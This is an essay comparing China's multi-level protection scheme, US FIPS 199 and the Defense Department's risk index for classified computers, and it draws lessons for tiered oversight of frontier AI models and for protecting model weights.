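# What Graded Cybersecurity Schemes Can Teach the Tiered Oversight of Frontier AI

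## What graded protection schemes do and why they matter for frontier AI

Under a graded protection scheme, an authority sorts computer systems into levels and sets stricter security duties for the higher ones. A town library's website might be near the bottom and the control system of a power grid near the top. China applies such a scheme to almost every organisation that runs a network. The United States has one for the computers of its federal agencies and another, with older roots, for machines that hold classified information. More recently, legislators and AI companies have begun to sort AI models in much the same way, with heavier duties for models that take more computation to train or that could do more harm. Authorities have decades of experience with graded schemes for computers, a fair amount of it bad, while tiers for AI are only a few years old.

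### Why sort systems at all

Guards, vetted staff, isolated networks and outside testers all cost money, and most computer systems hold nothing that would justify them. An authority could in principle demand the strongest known safeguards for every system, but much of that money would be wasted.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history of American computer security policy, describes how the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command faced this problem around 1970. The command mostly flew unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to handle both on the same mainframes, with uncleared users still logged on. Clearing every user would have imposed the burdens of secrecy on work that was nearly all unclassified. In 1972, a panel of experts advising the Air Force estimated that the lack of machines that could keep the two kinds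 of work separate cost $100 million a year. The panel was arguing for a research programme, so its estimate may be high.

Chinese officials gave similar reasons for their own scheme in *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System*, a 2004 notice from the Ministry of Public Security and three other bodies (translated by DigiChina, a Stanford project). They complained that security work had no clear priorities and that supervisors had no standard to inspect against. They expected grading to hold down costs and steer resources towards the networks that matter most to national security and the economy.

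Inspectors are also scarce, and the names of the five Chinese levels amount to a plan for rationing inspectors' time: self-protection, guided protection, supervised protection, mandatory protection and specially controlled protection. DigiChina's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), the detailed rules that followed three years later, require the police to inspect Level 3 systems at least once a year and Level 4 systems at least once every six months. Operators at Level 2 file paperwork and receive guidance, while those at Level 1 follow the standards on their own and need not file.

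Grading saves effort only if the levels reflect real differences in harm. Under-grading happens when an operator, by error or on purpose, assigns a system a lower level than the rules require. The system then loses some of its safeguards, and inspectors no longer look at it, so the wrong level becomes harder to find.

### The steps every scheme shares

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards for US federal agencies, has set out the procedure most explicitly. *Risk Management Framework (RMF) Overview* lists six steps: categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor. NIST revised the full framework, *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2018, and a short NIST guide (2024) adds a "prepare" step at the start, in which an organisation, among other things, names the people who will carry out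 the other steps. Chinese and military officials use different terms and divide the steps differently, but all three schemes involve the same work.

Grading starts with deciding which machines and programs count as one system, because this system boundary determines what everyone will examine later. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a case where the boundary was in the wrong place. The IBM 4758 was a tamper-resistant card that banks used to store cryptographic keys. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh and sensors for temperature and X-rays, and it earned level 4, the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic modules. The evaluators had examined the hardware and core software, but not the IBM program on the card that controlled who could extract which keys. In 2001, it took two days of computing to find two weak keys. An attacker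 could combine these into one strong key that the card would accept, then use that key to read out the rest. The card's rating applied to a product, whereas the Chinese and federal schemes grade whole systems, but a system's operator can just as easily leave a component outside the boundary.

The next step is grading, which is usually done by the operator rather than the authority. The Chinese rules of 2007 call this principle "self-classification and self-protection", but they also add checks. A supervising department, where one exists, must approve the level, a national expert committee reviews anything proposed for Level 4 or above, and the police can tell an operator to grade again. US agencies also grade their own systems. Both countries grade systems by how much harm a failure would cause, while the military tradition is to start from how secret the information is.

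The level then determines the control baseline, the set of safeguards required at that level. In the federal scheme the baseline is a starting point, and NIST tells agencies to tailor and supplement it to suit their own risks and local conditions. This allows sensible adjustments but also disagreement about what the level requires.

Assessment comes after the operator has installed the safeguards. In NIST's version, assessors check whether the safeguards are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A system can have safeguards in place that don't produce that outcome. Schemes differ in who does the assessment, and in China, operators at Level 3 and above must hire an approved outside body.

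Authorisation is a separate step from assessment. An assessor reports on how well the safeguards work, and a senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the American schemes, the official's signed acceptance of that risk is the authorisation to operate. The nearest Chinese counterpart is a filing certificate, which the police issue within ten working days if the paperwork is in order and the level is correct. Under the 2007 rules, the operator of a new system could file up to 30 days after it began operating. The Ministry of Public Security has since tightened this, and new networks at Level 3 and above must pass an assessment before they begin operating.

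A level can become outdated, so the last step is to monitor the system and re-grade it when it or its use changes. The 2004 Chinese notice told operators to determine the level again when a system's application or scope changed. In the 2007 rules, the first item on the police inspectors' checklist is whether the original level is still accurate.

### Three schemes

China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) began with a State Council decree. DigiChina's *Computer Information System Security Protection Regulations of the People’s Republic of China* (1994) shows that the decree settled little. It put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of computer security nationwide and required graded protection, but left the ministry to work out the standards with other departments. The army kept its own rules. The five levels were introduced in 2004 and the working procedures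 in 2007. The levels run from Level 1, where damage to the system would harm only the rights and interests of individuals and organisations, to Level 5, where it would do especially grave harm to national security. Systems that hold state secrets have a separate set of three levels under the secrecy authorities.

The Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, gave the scheme the force of a national statute and bound all "network operators". According to Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, that term covers every entity that uses a network to operate or provide services. New technical standards in 2019, known as MLPS 2.0, extended the scheme to cloud platforms, mobile systems, connected devices and industrial controls.

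For some years it was unclear who was in charge. The same law created a category of "critical information infrastructure", and the Cyberspace Administration of China, a newer agency, was supposed to coordinate its protection. In their introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of guidance on both regimes, Graham Webster and Paul Triolo judged that the police ministry had gained much of the authority, though the Cyberspace Administration still reviewed what operators buy.

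Legislators amended China's Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. MLPS is now in Article 23 of the English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Critical infrastructure must still have extra protection in addition to MLPS. The main change for operators is higher fines. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) puts the old maximum for an ordinary network operator that failed to meet its protection duties at 100,000 yuan, about $14,300. The maximum is now 2 million yuan where the consequences are grave, and 10 million for operators of critical infrastructure where they are especially grave. A new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and computing power, and for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it sets no levels for AI models.

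The American civilian scheme is younger and narrower. In 2002 Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which told NIST to write a standard for grading systems, guidelines on which kinds of information belong in each grade, and minimum safeguards for each grade. NIST finished the grading standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), in February 2004. It has three levels, low, moderate and high, and covers federal systems whether an agency or its contractor runs them, but not classified information or national security systems. State governments and private companies may choose to use it. NIST writes the standards but does not enforce them, and each agency grades and authorises its own systems. One purpose of the common scale is to let agencies report on their security to the White House budget office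 and Congress in the same terms.

Of the three schemes, the accreditation of classified systems was conceived first. Until the 1960s the military protected computers by locking them in vaults. Time-sharing, which let many people use one machine from distant terminals, ended that practice. In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), proposed that no computer should handle classified information until experts acting for the responsible official had certified it, and that the certificate should state the highest classification the machine could hold. The levels are therefore the government's own secrecy markings, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, plus special-access categories.

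Ware's task force recommended certifying a system's design and each installation, then recertifying at intervals and after malfunctions or changes to hardware or software. It wanted people from outside the organisation to do some of the testing and, for sensitive systems, some break-in attempts to be unannounced. The task force set no intervals for recertification, expecting them to settle with experience, and acknowledged that certification was "not a fully developed technique". It was advising the Defense Department, which kept the report classified until 1975, but the recommendations lasted. Lipner finds the certification measures not radically different from the department's rules of the 2010s, and Murdoch and colleagues trace the Orange Book, the department's later criteria for grading computer products, to the same report. National security systems today have their own grading instruction,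 issued by an interagency committee, and NIST describes that instruction as similar to its own guidance.

### Tiers for AI models

Tiered oversight of frontier AI applies this arrangement to the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator or the developer assigns a model, or the company behind it, to a tier, which determines duties such as testing before release, reporting incidents or strengthening protection against theft. The trigger may be a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, or a capability threshold, based on what the model can do, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training computation exceeds a set amount, and places extra duties on its provider. California's 2025 law on frontier models also starts from compute. Anthropic and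 OpenAI have published their own frameworks, which are based mainly on capabilities.

Oversight of frontier AI can grade two different things, and cybersecurity schemes apply much more directly to the first, which is how well a developer protects a model from theft and tampering. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, stored on ordinary servers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Those servers are an information system like any other. FIPS 199 grades such systems by the harm that would follow if outsiders read the data, altered it or cut off access to it, and an assessor can apply all three criteria to stored model weights unchanged.

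The other grade is for how dangerous the model is. Neither FIPS 199 nor MLPS measures this, because both grade the harm that follows when a system's security fails or somebody damages it. A model can do harm while working as built, without any break-in, because a customer asks it for help with something harmful. A model can also rate high on one grade and low on the other. A company might guard a harmless model closely because it cost a great deal to train, while a model whose developer has published the weights may still be dangerous even though it has no secret left to steal.

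A model's danger and its security are connected in one way. If a model could help someone build a weapon, a thief who copies it gets that help without the developer's filters, so a higher danger grade is a reason for stronger security. But strong security is not evidence that a model is safe to release.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from graded cybersecurity schemes carries over to AI only if the mechanism that produced it is also present there. Resemblance is a poor guide to what AI regulators should copy, because although both fields have levels, thresholds, assessors and paperwork, a failure in one may have causes that are absent from the other. Even when the mechanism is present, the strength of its effect in AI is uncertain, because factors specific to AI may outweigh it.

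Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory certifying security products that had lost its licence for poor work, and they reported that strict laboratories complained of losing business. Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories an incentive to be lenient. That incentive doesn't depend on the type of product, so it also applies to AI evaluators when the developer chooses and pays them, but not when someone else does.

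In 1970, Ware's task force concluded that the technology of the day could secure a computer if every user had a clearance and every terminal was guarded, but not if uncleared people shared the machine. Much of the security came from vetting the users. An AI company can vet the few employees who handle its model weights, so the lesson applies almost fully to theft. The company cannot vet the public in the same way, so it lacks this protection against misuse by customers.

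## Setting a level by the harm a failure would cause

Under both MLPS and the US federal scheme, an operator sets a system's level by assuming that its security has failed and judging the damage. The likelihood of failure doesn't affect the level. NIST (2021) says this explicitly in its guide to grading federal systems, and under the Chinese standard the level depends only on whose interests would suffer and how badly. Leaving out likelihood avoids a circular dependency. The chance of a break-in depends on the safeguards, and the level determines the safeguards, so an operator who graded a system lower because it was well defended could then remove the defences.

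The two schemes count different people's harm, though, and this can put the same system in quite different places.

### The Chinese table

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2020), numbered GB/T 22240-2020, is the national standard for grading and replaced a 2008 edition. An operator starts by identifying whose interests a failure would harm. It considers national security first, then social order and the public interest, and finally the lawful rights and interests of citizens, companies and other organisations. It then decides whether the harm would be general, serious or especially serious, and looks up the level in a table.

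| Whose interests suffer | General harm | Serious harm | Especially serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, companies and other organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The row for citizens and companies goes no higher than Level 2. Code of China's *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020), a commercial translation of the standard, gives the same limit. However grave the harm to particular people or firms, a system can't be placed above Level 2 unless its failure would also harm the public or the state. A version of the table that circulated while officials were revising the standard had Level 3 for the gravest harm in this row, so they probably considered a higher limit. The choice matters because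 regular police inspections begin at Level 3.

The terms in the table are vague. *广播电视网络安全等级保护定级指南* (2020), a guide that the national broadcasting regulator (国家广播电视总局) based on the same standard, defines all three degrees of harm. Harm is general if an organisation's main functions continue and the financial losses and social effects are small. It is serious if those functions are badly impaired, losses are higher and the social effects spread further. It is especially serious if the organisation can no longer do its work, or if losses are extremely high and the social effects wide. None of the definitions mentions death. The table's rows are also broad. Social order includes medical care, teaching and public transport, while national security extends from territorial integrity to the order of the market economy and "cultural strength".

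Two honest operators could still grade the same system differently, so regulators in some sectors have narrowed the choice. The broadcasting guide sets minimum levels. For the system that puts programmes on air, the minimum is Level 4 at a national broadcaster and Level 3 at a provincial, city or county one. For production systems, it is Level 2 at every broadcaster.

*网络和信息系统分类表*, a table by securities officials that sorts securities and futures systems into five classes separate from the MLPS levels, starts from a similar grid of harms. But a broker can classify its real-time trading system by counting users. The system is in class four if it averaged more than a million active users a day over the last 20 trading days, class three if it averaged more than 100,000, and class two if it averaged more than 1,000. An inspector can check a user count far more easily than a claim about "serious"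 harm, but the count measures only how many people a failure would affect, not how badly.

Under the national standard, the operator uses the harm table twice, first supposing that someone has leaked, altered or destroyed the system's information, and then that the system has stopped providing its service. The higher of the two grades becomes the system's level. An archive of sensitive files that a few officials consult might get a high grade for its information and a low one for its service, while a public timetable site might get the reverse. The State Administration for Market Regulation suggests judging a loss of service by the area covered, the number of users or the volume of business, and damage to information by the money lost directly and the cost of recovery.

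### From a proposed level to a filed one

An operator who arrives at Level 1 can stop there. From Level 2 up, the result is only a proposal, and the operator must convene security experts and people who know the business to write an opinion on whether the level is reasonable. The result then goes to the supervising department, if the industry has one. The 2007 rules required expert review only for Level 4 and above, so review now covers more levels, though the operator now assembles the panel itself.

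The police come last, and the level becomes final only when they accept the filing.

Level 1 systems are exempt from all three checks, so an operator who wrongly grades a Level 2 system as Level 1 escapes them. The police can't order a new grading of a system they don't know about.

### The federal formula

In FIPS 199, NIST names three security objectives: confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure), integrity (no unauthorised changes) and availability (no loss of access). An agency rates the impact of failing at each one and writes the result, the security category, as

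SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

where each impact is low, moderate or high. A low impact is a "limited" adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals. The organisation can still perform its primary functions, though noticeably less well, and any financial loss or injury is minor. A moderate impact is "serious": the functions continue but suffer significantly, and people may come to significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. A high impact is "severe or catastrophic". The organisation can't perform one or more of its primary functions, or it suffers major financial loss, or people die or receive life-threatening injuries.

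Agencies apply the formula to kinds of information before they apply it to information systems. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) gives them a starting point, with provisional ratings for many kinds of government work. Higher education is low on all three objectives. Space operations are low for confidentiality, because civilian missions are supposed to be open, but high for integrity and availability, because corrupted or missing data could kill people. These ratings are defaults, and Stine and colleagues warn auditors against using them as a definitive checklist. A federal agency may rate its information higher or lower if it documents its reasons, whereas a Chinese broadcaster may not go below its regulator's table.

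NIST sets out the procedure in four steps. The agency first lists every type of information that the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. It then takes the provisional rating for each type from the catalogue, or works one out from the FIPS 199 definitions if the catalogue has no entry. Next, it adjusts those ratings to its own circumstances, such as its mission, legal duties, the timing of its work and whom it shares data with. Finally, it combines the ratings into a category for the system.

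The rule for combining ratings is called the high-water mark. A system's confidentiality rating is the highest confidentiality rating of any type of information on it, and integrity and availability work the same way. The agency then takes the highest of these three ratings as the system's overall level.

Between these two operations, the agency may raise a rating because of factors that apply to the whole system. Stine and colleagues name the system's use, its connections and the total information it contains. In their example, leaking a small amount of pension information does limited damage, but leaking a large amount could significantly harm the agency. NIST also gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military base. The plant's control system holds sensor readings, for which secrecy doesn't matter but accuracy and uptime are critical, and routine office information, which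 is rated low in all three categories. The high-water mark is therefore low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of information about the control system itself could help an attacker.

NIST recommends that the agency have a formal process for checking grades against its priorities and review the grades at least every three years, but no one outside the agency has a role like that of the Chinese police.

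### One hospital under both schemes

Suppose a large public hospital has an electronic records system that holds the notes, test results and prescriptions of two million patients, along with staff rotas and other office information. Doctors also order drugs through it. If it goes down, the wards can work from printed summaries for several hours.

In the first case, the hospital is in the Chinese province of Guangdong, where a local industry association, 广东省计算机信息网络安全协会, has written a grading guide for hospitals, *医疗机构信息系统等级保护定级工作指南* (2023). The guide advises against grading a single server or terminal alone, so the databases, software and terminals count together as one system. It also rules out harm to national security for the province's hospitals, which leaves the lower two rows of interests, the public's and the patients'.

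A leak of two million medical records would cause legal trouble and alarm well beyond the hospital, and tampering would disrupt treatment across the region. That is serious harm to the public interest, so the information grade is Level 3. The harm to patients alone could justify no more than Level 2. An outage would badly impair the hospital's main functions, although the printed summaries would keep them from stopping altogether. That is serious harm to social order, so the service grade is also Level 3. The association's shortcut for the service grade gives a clinical system three points if the hospital is in the top of China's three hospital classes. The overall level is the higher of the two grades, in this case Level 3, and it then goes to outside experts, the local health commission and the police.

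Suppose a US federal agency runs the hospital. It must rate health care delivery and routine administration separately. Stine and colleagues provisionally rate health care delivery low for confidentiality, high for integrity and low for availability. Integrity is high because an altered record could lead to the wrong treatment and a death. They allow moderate confidentiality where a system holds medical records under privacy law, and the agency chooses that rating. They also allow moderate or high availability where delay could threaten life. This hospital chooses moderate because it has printed summaries to fall back on, much as Stine and colleagues accept moderate for air traffic control systems because their designers planned for outages.

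| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care delivery, provisional | Low | High | Low |
| Health care delivery, adjusted | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Routine administration | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The system's overall level is high, the top of the federal scale, but it sits in the middle of the Chinese scale. The American hospital wouldn't necessarily be better protected, because protection depends on the control baseline attached to each level. The more informative difference is that one plausible death from one altered prescription was enough for the top federal level, whereas in China the system rose above Level 2 only because its failure would disrupt care for a whole region.

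Changing the size of the hospital makes this clearer. In a small township hospital with the same software, an altered prescription could still kill a patient, so the federal level remains high. The Chinese level would probably fall to 2, since the harm would reach few people beyond the hospital's own patients. It could fall further under the Guangdong guide, whose scoring annex gives harm to citizens one point at every degree of severity. With another single point for a clinical system in a bottom-class hospital, the total is Level 1, and no outsider reviews it. That contradicts the national table, which 广东省计算机信息网络安全协会 reprints a few pages earlier and which would give Level 2 for serious harm. (Small hospitals that share one county-wide system are an exception, and must score it as a top-class hospital would.)

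A single records platform for an entire country would rate no higher than the hospital under FIPS 199, because high is already the top level. Under China's MLPS, it could reach level 4. MLPS separates the hospital from the national platform because it has five levels, which depend partly on how far the harm spreads. FIPS 199 gives both the same level as the township hospital.

### What the high-water mark buys and what it costs

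Three ratings with three possible values each make 27 combinations. The high-water mark reduces them to three levels, so NIST needs to write only three control baselines. One combination comes out low, seven moderate and 19 high. Real systems aren't spread evenly across the combinations, but the rule clearly pushes systems towards higher levels.

Rating a system by its most sensitive information makes sense for security, because all the information on it shares passwords, network routes and encryption keys. An intruder who gets in through the hospital's staff rota may be able to reach the prescriptions, so weak protection for the rota would endanger both. FIPS 199 therefore requires password files and similar information to be protected as strongly as the most sensitive user information on the system. The rule also limits the effect of mistakes. If three types of information all deserve a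 high rating, an agency can underrate two of them and still arrive at the right level.

The drawback is that one high rating raises the baseline for everything else. The hospital needs strong protection against tampering but only moderate protection for confidentiality and availability, yet it starts from the high baseline for all three. Its managers can remove the surplus safeguards afterwards, but that takes extra work, and they must justify each one they drop.

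Mistakes also tend to raise a system's level. Suppose a system that should be moderate holds ten types of information, each with three ratings. If each of the 30 ratings had an independent 2 per cent chance of being high by mistake, the system would be rated high about 45 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). Real mistakes aren't independent, since the same cautious person often makes all 30 judgements, but the system takes its highest rating, so a single mistake can still raise its level.

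When one rating sets the level for a whole system, an operator can under-grade the system by lowering that rating alone. In the hospital, only integrity is rated high, so the whole system would drop to moderate if the managers persuaded themselves that tampering would cause no more than significant injury. The hospital could also cut costs honestly, by moving the rotas to a separate system with its own level. The Chinese broadcasting regulator, 国家广播电视总局, permits operators to split large systems for this purpose, so that money goes where it is needed. The saving is real only if an intruder can't cross from one part to the other.

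The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the interagency body that sets rules for US national security systems, keeps the FIPS 199 category but does not collapse its three ratings into one. Under its instruction *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2014), a system can be moderate for confidentiality, high for integrity and moderate for availability, and its operator selects safeguards for each objective at that objective's rating. CNSS argues that this allocates safeguards more finely and leaves less tailoring for later. The hospital would get strong protection against tampering without the strictest secrecy measures.

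This took more work in advance, because the committee had to go through the catalogue of safeguards and record which of the three objectives each one serves. Many safeguards serve more than one (a good login system protects all three), so the saving is likely to be smaller than the separate ratings suggest. CNSS also bars managers from changing a system's category to get stricter or looser safeguards. They must instead argue for those safeguards when they tailor the baseline. This rule, which would be sensible under any scheme, keeps the record of how much harm a failure would do separate from the decision about how much to spend on preventing it. A regulator who rated an AI model's dangers separately by domain would also have to choose between one overall tier and several ratings.

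### Harm to the operator and harm to the public

The provisional rating for medical confidentiality is "low", which looks odd because most patients would not call the leak of their records a low-impact event. Stine and colleagues choose this rating because they ask how disclosure would affect the agency's ability to deliver care, and a hospital can go on treating people after a leak. Even when they allow a moderate rating for private medical records, they justify it by serious consequences "for agency operations". NIST has noticed the gap, at least in part, and its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revision, includes proposals to give privacy a better place in grading.

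The federal definitions count harm to individuals, and NIST wants agencies to apply them with the overall national interest in view. But the definitions put the organisation first, and the organisation itself judges the harm. This is tolerable in a government agency because its operations are mostly public services. If a pensions agency can't perform its primary function, pensioners go without money, so the damage to the agency is a fair proxy for the damage to them.

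A private company's operations are a much worse proxy for harm to the public. Suppose an AI developer used the FIPS 199 definitions to grade the servers that hold its model weights. The theft of an expensive but harmless model would be a major financial loss and earn a high rating. The theft of a cheap model that could help someone build a weapon might cost the company very little. The rating could still be high because people might die, but only if the company gave full weight to harm that falls on strangers, results from someone else's crime and may never be traced back to the company. The formula has no step that would reveal that harm to the organisation no longer tracks harm to the public.

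The Chinese table handles this case better. It counts the operator's own losses in the row for citizens and companies, where they can justify Level 2 at most. Only harm to the public or the state takes a system higher. This makes sense because a company already has reasons to protect what is valuable to it and needs a regulator mainly for harm that others would bear. The Chinese ordering seems the better one to copy for rules on the theft of model weights.

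The table puts a company's own losses and a patient's possible death in the same row, so the same maximum level applies to both. Applied to AI, it would keep a model that could gravely harm individual users at a low tier until someone decided that the cases had become a matter of social order. An AI rule could avoid this by using separate rows for harm to the operator and harm to other people. It would also need more levels at the top than FIPS 199 has, since a scale that rates both one death and a million deaths as "high" can't single out the models that most need attention.

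How far this problem applies to AI depends on who sets the tier and by what measure. A compute threshold requires no judgement of harm, so a developer can't bias the result in its own favour, although compute may be a poor measure of harm. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, already refers to harm to the public. But if the developer decides whether its model has crossed that threshold, it has an incentive to say no, because it would pay for the safeguards while other people would bear most of the harm from a wrong answer.

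A CNSS footnote offers a partial remedy. When an organisation rates the confidentiality of its information, it should consider the worst case for itself and for every other US organisation that holds the same information. The footnote does not cover private citizens or other countries, but an AI regulator could widen the rule to include anyone a stolen or misused model might harm.

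## Setting a level by who has access: classified systems

The US Defense Department graded its classified computers by comparing the most sensitive data on a machine with the least trusted person using it. The wider the gap, the stronger the machine's security had to be. FIPS 199 and MLPS don't consider how far an operator can trust its users, so a hospital's records system gets the same level whether its users are all long-serving doctors or include unvetted temporary staff.

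### One machine, several levels of secrecy

Suppose a headquarters keeps Top Secret war plans and Secret supply records. On paper, they go into separate safes, and a supply officer with a Secret clearance gets the combination to only one. If both are stored on one computer, they share its memory and disks, and only software keeps the officer from reading the war plans. This is the problem of multilevel security, in which one machine holds information at several levels of secrecy and some users are not cleared to see all of it.

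The software can fail in two ways. A programming error might let the officer open a forbidden file directly. Or somebody might hide instructions in an ordinary program (a Trojan horse), so that when a fully cleared general runs it, it copies the war plans into a file the officer can read. The general is allowed to read the plans and to write the other file, so checking each permission separately won't catch the copying. The machine also has to stop information from flowing from a higher level to a lower one.

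Early classified computer systems were hard on users. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of his years in military computer security, Schaefer recalls ADEPT-50, which the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and only people with access to all of those files could read it, which often meant only the author could.

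### The risk index

The department's Orange Book of 1983 ranked computer products in classes from D, the weakest, to A1, but a buyer still had to work out which class a particular site needed. Schaefer credits George Jelen with raising that question and Roger Schell, the deputy director of the department's Computer Security Center, with the method for answering it. The method appears in the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), numbered CSC-STD-003-85. It starts from a subtraction:

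Risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Rmax rates the most sensitive data on the system and Rmin rates the clearance of its least cleared user.

| Rating | Least cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | No clearance, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified information | Sensitive but unclassified |
| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
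| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories containing Secret data |
| 6 | As for 5, plus permission for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of which contains Secret or Top Secret data |
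| 7 | As for 5, plus permission for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories containing Secret or Top Secret data |

A category is a restriction on top of the classification, such as NOFORN, which bars foreign nationals. Categories count towards Rmax only if some users lack permission for them.

The numbers in the formula are judgements, and the Center adjusted the results it didn't believe. If Rmin equals or exceeds Rmax, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users may not see. Top Secret clearance has two grades but plain Top Secret data has only one, so a user with the lower grade would produce an index of 1. The Center sets it to 0. Top Secret data also rates two points above Secret, where the other steps are one point, because its loss would do "exceptionally grave" rather than "serious" damage.

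*Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (Neugent and Olson, 1985), the official explanation of the standard, acknowledges that other factors affect risk, including the severity of the threat and how critical the mission is. The index uses clearances and classifications instead because everyone can apply them in the same way.

A second table turns the index into a minimum Orange Book class.

| Risk index | Open environment | Closed environment |
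|---|---|---|
| 0, dedicated mode | No minimum | No minimum |
| 0, system high mode | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | Beyond the technology of the time | Beyond the technology of the time |

One footnote to these entries allows a system-high machine with nothing sensitive on it to be C1. Another raises the minimum at an index of 1 to B2 if the machine holds classified data and some users lack even a Confidential clearance, or if it holds more than two types of compartmented information.

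An environment is closed if the people who write and maintain its applications hold sufficient clearances (at least Secret, where the data is Secret or above) and the site controls changes tightly enough to keep malicious code out. Any other environment is open, and Neugent and Olson thought most were. They relied on programmers' clearances because they had few other ways to judge whether an application was safe. Product evaluators also considered developers' clearances. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), a product from cleared developers in a secure building, with full documentation, might earn a high rating for assurance, while an identical product without those credentials would probably rate much lower.

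The two 1985 documents differ on one entry. For an index of 5 in a closed environment, Neugent and Olson give A1, while the requirements list no class as adequate. Neugent and Olson also write that a closed environment makes it workable to have uncleared users on a system with Top Secret data. Both documents have the same date, so a mistake in one of the tables seems more likely than a change of mind.

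### The same data with two sets of users

A database holds Top Secret reports, without categories, in an open environment. In the first case, its 300 users are all analysts with Top Secret clearances and special background investigations. Rmax and Rmin are both 5, so the index is 0. The analysts don't all need to see every report, so the machine must still keep them out of each other's files. A C2 product, which can tell users apart and record what each one does, is enough.

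In the second case, the headquarters adds 20 supply officers with Secret clearances. The data is the same, but Rmin falls to 3, the index rises to 5 − 3 = 2, and the minimum class becomes B2. The machine must now label information by its secrecy, enforce those labels itself and resist a fair amount of deliberate attack. One supply officer would have the same effect as 20, because Rmin depends only on the least cleared user. If that officer had only a Confidential clearance, the index would be 3 and the class B3.

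People who never log in can also raise the index. The Center counts anyone who receives output from the system or supplies input to it, unless a responsible person reliably reviews that material first. In Neugent and Olson's example, a system with Secret data and users cleared to Confidential has an index of 1. If it sends reports marked "unclassified" to uncleared people and nobody checks them, the index rises to 3 and a B1 machine is no longer adequate.

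Unlike the civilian schemes, the risk index includes one part of likelihood, the chance that a user is disloyal or careless. Including likelihood would make the civilian schemes circular, but the risk index avoids this problem because a clearance is based on an investigation of the person, and nothing the operator does to the machine can change it.

### Restricting the users instead of improving the machine

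The headquarters can change who uses the old machine instead of buying a B2 machine. The department's modes of operation are standard ways to do this.

In dedicated mode, the machine handles one type or classification of information, and every user has both the clearance and a need to know everything on it. The mode can be permanent or last for a set period, so a site could run Top Secret work in the morning and Secret work in the afternoon if it cleared the machine in between. The Center prescribes no minimum class for this mode because security doesn't depend on the machine. In system high mode, every user has clearance for everything on the machine but doesn't need to see it all. In multilevel mode, some users lack the clearance for some of the data, so the machine has to keep those users from that data. There are also intermediate modes, such as compartmented mode, where everyone has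 at least a Top Secret clearance but not everyone has permission for every compartment.

The headquarters could therefore give the 20 supply officers a separate machine, or pay for Top Secret investigations and stay at C2 in system high mode. A special background investigation typically covered 15 years and included enquiries in the neighbourhoods where the person had lived. System high mode also requires staff to mark all output with the highest classification on the machine until someone has reviewed it by hand.

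More people can now read the war plans, too. An index of 0 means only that the site isn't relying on the machine to separate people with different clearances. Any of the 320 cleared users could still walk out with a report. Neugent and Olson suggest a stronger class where many users have only the minimum clearance or there is a large volume of the most sensitive data, but they leave that to the site's judgement.

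Some buyers asked for a higher class than the index called for. Schaefer recalls many contracts that required A1 products for closed sites running at system high, where he thought B1 was enough. At least one required A2, a class that the Center had dropped before publication because nobody could yet build it.

### Grading an AI model by who can use it

The index applies with little change to the theft of model weights. If ten engineers may copy the weights but 300 researchers run experiments on the same servers, the company has a multilevel problem. It can vet all 310 people, move the weights to separate machines, or strengthen the software that keeps the researchers from copying the weights.

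Under the 1985 definition, members of the public who send prompts to a model are users of the machine that holds its weights, because no responsible person has reviewed their input. If the weights were rated the same as Top Secret data, the index would be 5. Such a service is defensible because customers can only send and receive text and can't run their own programs on the server. Neugent and Olson accept restricted interfaces of this kind as one condition of a closed environment.

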